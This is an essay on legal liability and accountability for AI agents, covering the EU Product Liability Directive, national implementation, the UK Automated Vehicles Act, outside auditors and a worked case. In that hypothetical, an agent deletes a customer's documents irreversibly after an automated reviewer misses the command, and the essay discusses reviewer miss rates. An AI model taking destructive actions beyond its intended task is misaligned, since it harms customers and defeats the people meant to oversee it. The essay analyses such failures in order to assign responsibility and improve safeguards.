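The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, as corrected in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that older products stay under the old rules, but that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. This could happen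 quickly to many agents, because their suppliers often replace the models they run on.

Under the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2024), a claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. But if her claim is plausible, the court can make the company disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, but it may need a good audit log to do so.

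Courts must also consider whether a product designed to prevent damage failed to do so. This seems to apply to automated reviewers, but it doesn't settle whether every miss is a defect. A supplier that has published its reviewer's miss rate could argue that customers should have expected some misses. Manufacturers can't avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from an update they controlled or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

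Under the directive, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. The supplier of a defective agent could not reduce a customer's compensation because someone else's employee had approved the deletion that caused the loss, although it might try to recover some of the money from the employer. Suppliers therefore get less legal protection from having a person in the loop to take the blame.

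The directive does not cover many of the losses that agents cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, so purely financial losses are excluded. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) notes that consumers can claim for lost data, but the directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for professional purposes. A company like PocketOS therefore could not claim for its own database. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) contrasts the directive's protection against physical harm with JPMorgan's decision to leave customers with the losses from an AI agent.

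Each member state has to write the directive into national law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had drafts. Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that Germany's parliament had scheduled its vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that week that the bill had passed. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Until a country writes the directive into law, a customer there may be unable to use the new rules against a private company.

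National liability laws will also differ. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith reports that Germany is keeping this defence, while Finland will continue to exclude it. A supplier whose agent fails in a completely new way might therefore avoid liability in Germany but not in Finland.

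Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the criminal responsibility of the person in the driving seat. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to step in. A company then takes responsibility for how the car drives. While the system is driving, the person in the seat can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding, but must take over if the car signals them to and gives enough warning. The company must also nominate an individual to be responsible for the safety information it gives the government, and withholding such information can be a crime. In 2025, the government said it aimed to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

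The Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, because Uber's test car needed someone to watch it. But the Act prevents a company from marketing a car as self-driving while relying on the driver's constant attention. No similar rule stops companies from selling AI agents as autonomous and then relying on users to catch the agents' mistakes.

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and put government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

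Developers can change how a model behaves, so making them pay for damage gives them a reason to reduce unintended actions. But they often have little control over where a customer uses the model. In the AI Security Institute's July incident, for example, the institute itself had allowed internet access. A law that made only the developer pay would give the institute no financial reason to close the connection next time. The EU directive handles shared causes better, because a claimant can recover the full amount from any company liable for the same damage, and the companies can then divide the cost among themselves.

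### Auditors from outside

Courts act after a harm, and only if someone sues, but an outside auditor can look for weaknesses earlier. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September.

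Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled. An auditor can begin by examining records and permissions, but can't say whether a company meets the standards until they are set. The commitments also cover only six companies, and a firm that deploys an agent built by one of them would still need its own checks.

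Passi and Singh recommend that such firms secure audit rights, including access to incident records, independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures. A firm can most easily obtain these rights before it signs a contract, because after an accident the supplier holds the evidence and has a reason to keep it private.

### Who answers for one deletion

Suppose a company stores documents for its customers online and uses an agent to close abandoned accounts. The head of customer support is the agent's named owner. An automated reviewer checks the agent's commands, which are recorded in a log that the agent can't alter. The agent deletes the documents of a customer who rarely logs in but had not abandoned her account. The reviewer allowed the deletion because it seemed to fit the agent's task, and the company has no backup.

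According to the log, a database administrator gave the agent permission to delete any account. If the owner had asked only for permission to mark accounts as closed, the administrator has to explain why the agent received more. If the owner insisted on full permission because it would save a week's work, she is responsible for that choice and the administrator for granting the permission. Either of them could have limited the agent to marking accounts as closed and kept the records for 30 days.

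Nobody at the company chose the reviewer's verdict, but the owner chose to rely on it. Suppose the agent attempts ten dangerous deletions in a month and the reviewer blocks each with a probability of 89 per cent, as in Anthropic's test. If its misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

The owner could therefore have known that a loss was more likely than not. The real chance was probably higher, because reviewers have done much worse on vague clean-up tasks like this one. If the supplier gave her misleading figures or replaced the model without telling her, the supplier is also responsible for the miss.

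The head of infrastructure was in charge of backups and had postponed them. If the finance director had refused to pay for them, that decision also needs explaining. The owner has to explain why she let the agent start before anyone had shown her a successful restoration. Several people can be responsible for the same loss, and one person's failure doesn't excuse the others.

Finally, the executive who approved the deployment is accountable for whether its benefits justified the remaining risk and whether the owner had enough authority to do her job. If the executive overruled the owner's request to wait for backups, most of the blame should move to the executive.

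Now suppose the company has no reviewer or named owner, and an employee approves each deletion instead. The employee has approved 200 that day, and each prompt shows only an account number and the last login date. The table compares the two schemes.

| What the company has to explain | With a named owner | With an employee's click |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to delete records | The administrator, and the owner if she asked for it | The administrator, if anyone asks |
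| Failure to stop the command | The owner, and the supplier if it misled her | The employee |
| Missing backup | The head of infrastructure, or whoever refused the money | The same people, if anyone asks |
| Decision to deploy | The executive who approved it | The executive, who can point out that a person approved every deletion |

The administrator, the head of infrastructure and the executive had the same control in both cases. But the second scheme makes it easy for an investigation to stop at the employee. The company could warn her, leave the permission and the backups as they are, and lose another customer's records the following month. Holding her responsible would be fairer if she reviewed three deletions a day and could see each account's history.

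The customer's claim is mostly the same in both cases. The company will usually owe her compensation if its employee was careless or if it broke its contract. In the EU, she may also be able to claim for her lost family papers from the manufacturer of a defective agent. The manufacturer could be the storage company itself if it developed the agent for its own use. A dentist who lost patient files in the same way could not claim under the directive and would have to rely on other law.

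### Whether liability discourages useful agents

Companies may avoid a useful agent if they have to pay for every harm it causes. In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell gave a reason to think this is often desirable. When companies pay only for harm caused by carelessness, they can take reasonable precautions and ignore the harm that remains, so they may do too much of a risky activity. If they pay for all the harm, they have a reason to ask whether the activity is worthwhile. For example, a company that pays for all the harm would still gain from an agent that saves it €50,000 a year and causes €8,000 of damage to customers, but it would lose money if the damage were €60,000.

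This reasoning works less well when most of the benefit goes to other people. A clinic might earn little from an agent that finds dangerous drug combinations, even if its patients gain a lot. Liability rules can also favour people over safer machines. If the clinic pays for a doctor's mistake only when the doctor was careless, but someone always pays for the agent's, the clinic may keep the doctor even if the agent makes half as many mistakes. Comparable rules for both would remove this bias but leave some patients to bear the cost of mistakes when nobody was careless.

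The EU directive is less strict than the objection assumes, because it requires a defect, leaves out most business losses and exempts free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Some European lawmakers think it leaves too many victims without help. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents with agents. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties are divided. A Green member of the European Parliament rejected the appeal to innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison works for an agent that deletes family papers, but it works less well where the alternative is a person who makes more mistakes, because people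 can avoid a faulty charger without accepting a greater risk.

### Owners as scapegoats and audits as ritual

A named owner can become a moral crumple zone as easily as an employee at a prompt, and is easier to identify. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes an incident that Amazon traced to an engineer who had acted on an AI agent's bad advice. The company then required reviews by senior engineers, which rely on the kind of human checking Brandwine distrusts. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, accused the company of putting more effort into defending its AI's reputation than its engineers'. The newsletter earns its money by criticising Amazon's cloud, but its complaint identifies a real risk, because a company that sells AI has a reason to find a person at fault.

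Companies can reduce this risk by writing down the owner's powers and objections before deployment. If she asked for a backup and an executive refused, the record should include both the request and the refusal. The executive should also sign the decision to deploy, so that the owner isn't held responsible for a risk that someone more senior accepted. If no owner has ever delayed a deployment without harming her career, the company is probably blaming owners for decisions they have no real authority over.

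In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, which can leave people reassured but poorly informed. An auditor of the storage company might correctly confirm that every agent has an owner, a reviewer and a log, and give the company a clean report a week before the deletion, even though none of these safeguards could restore the records.

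A more useful audit would try to make the safeguards fail. The auditor could use the agent's credentials to attempt a deletion in a copy of the live system, send the reviewer misleading clean-up tasks, and ask staff to restore one customer's records on the spot. The auditor could also ask the owner, without warning, what the agent is allowed to delete and how often the reviewer misses problems. These tests would cost more than checking documents, and a company that knew them in advance could prepare for them. But the restoration test would have revealed the missing backup before the customer lost her father's letters.
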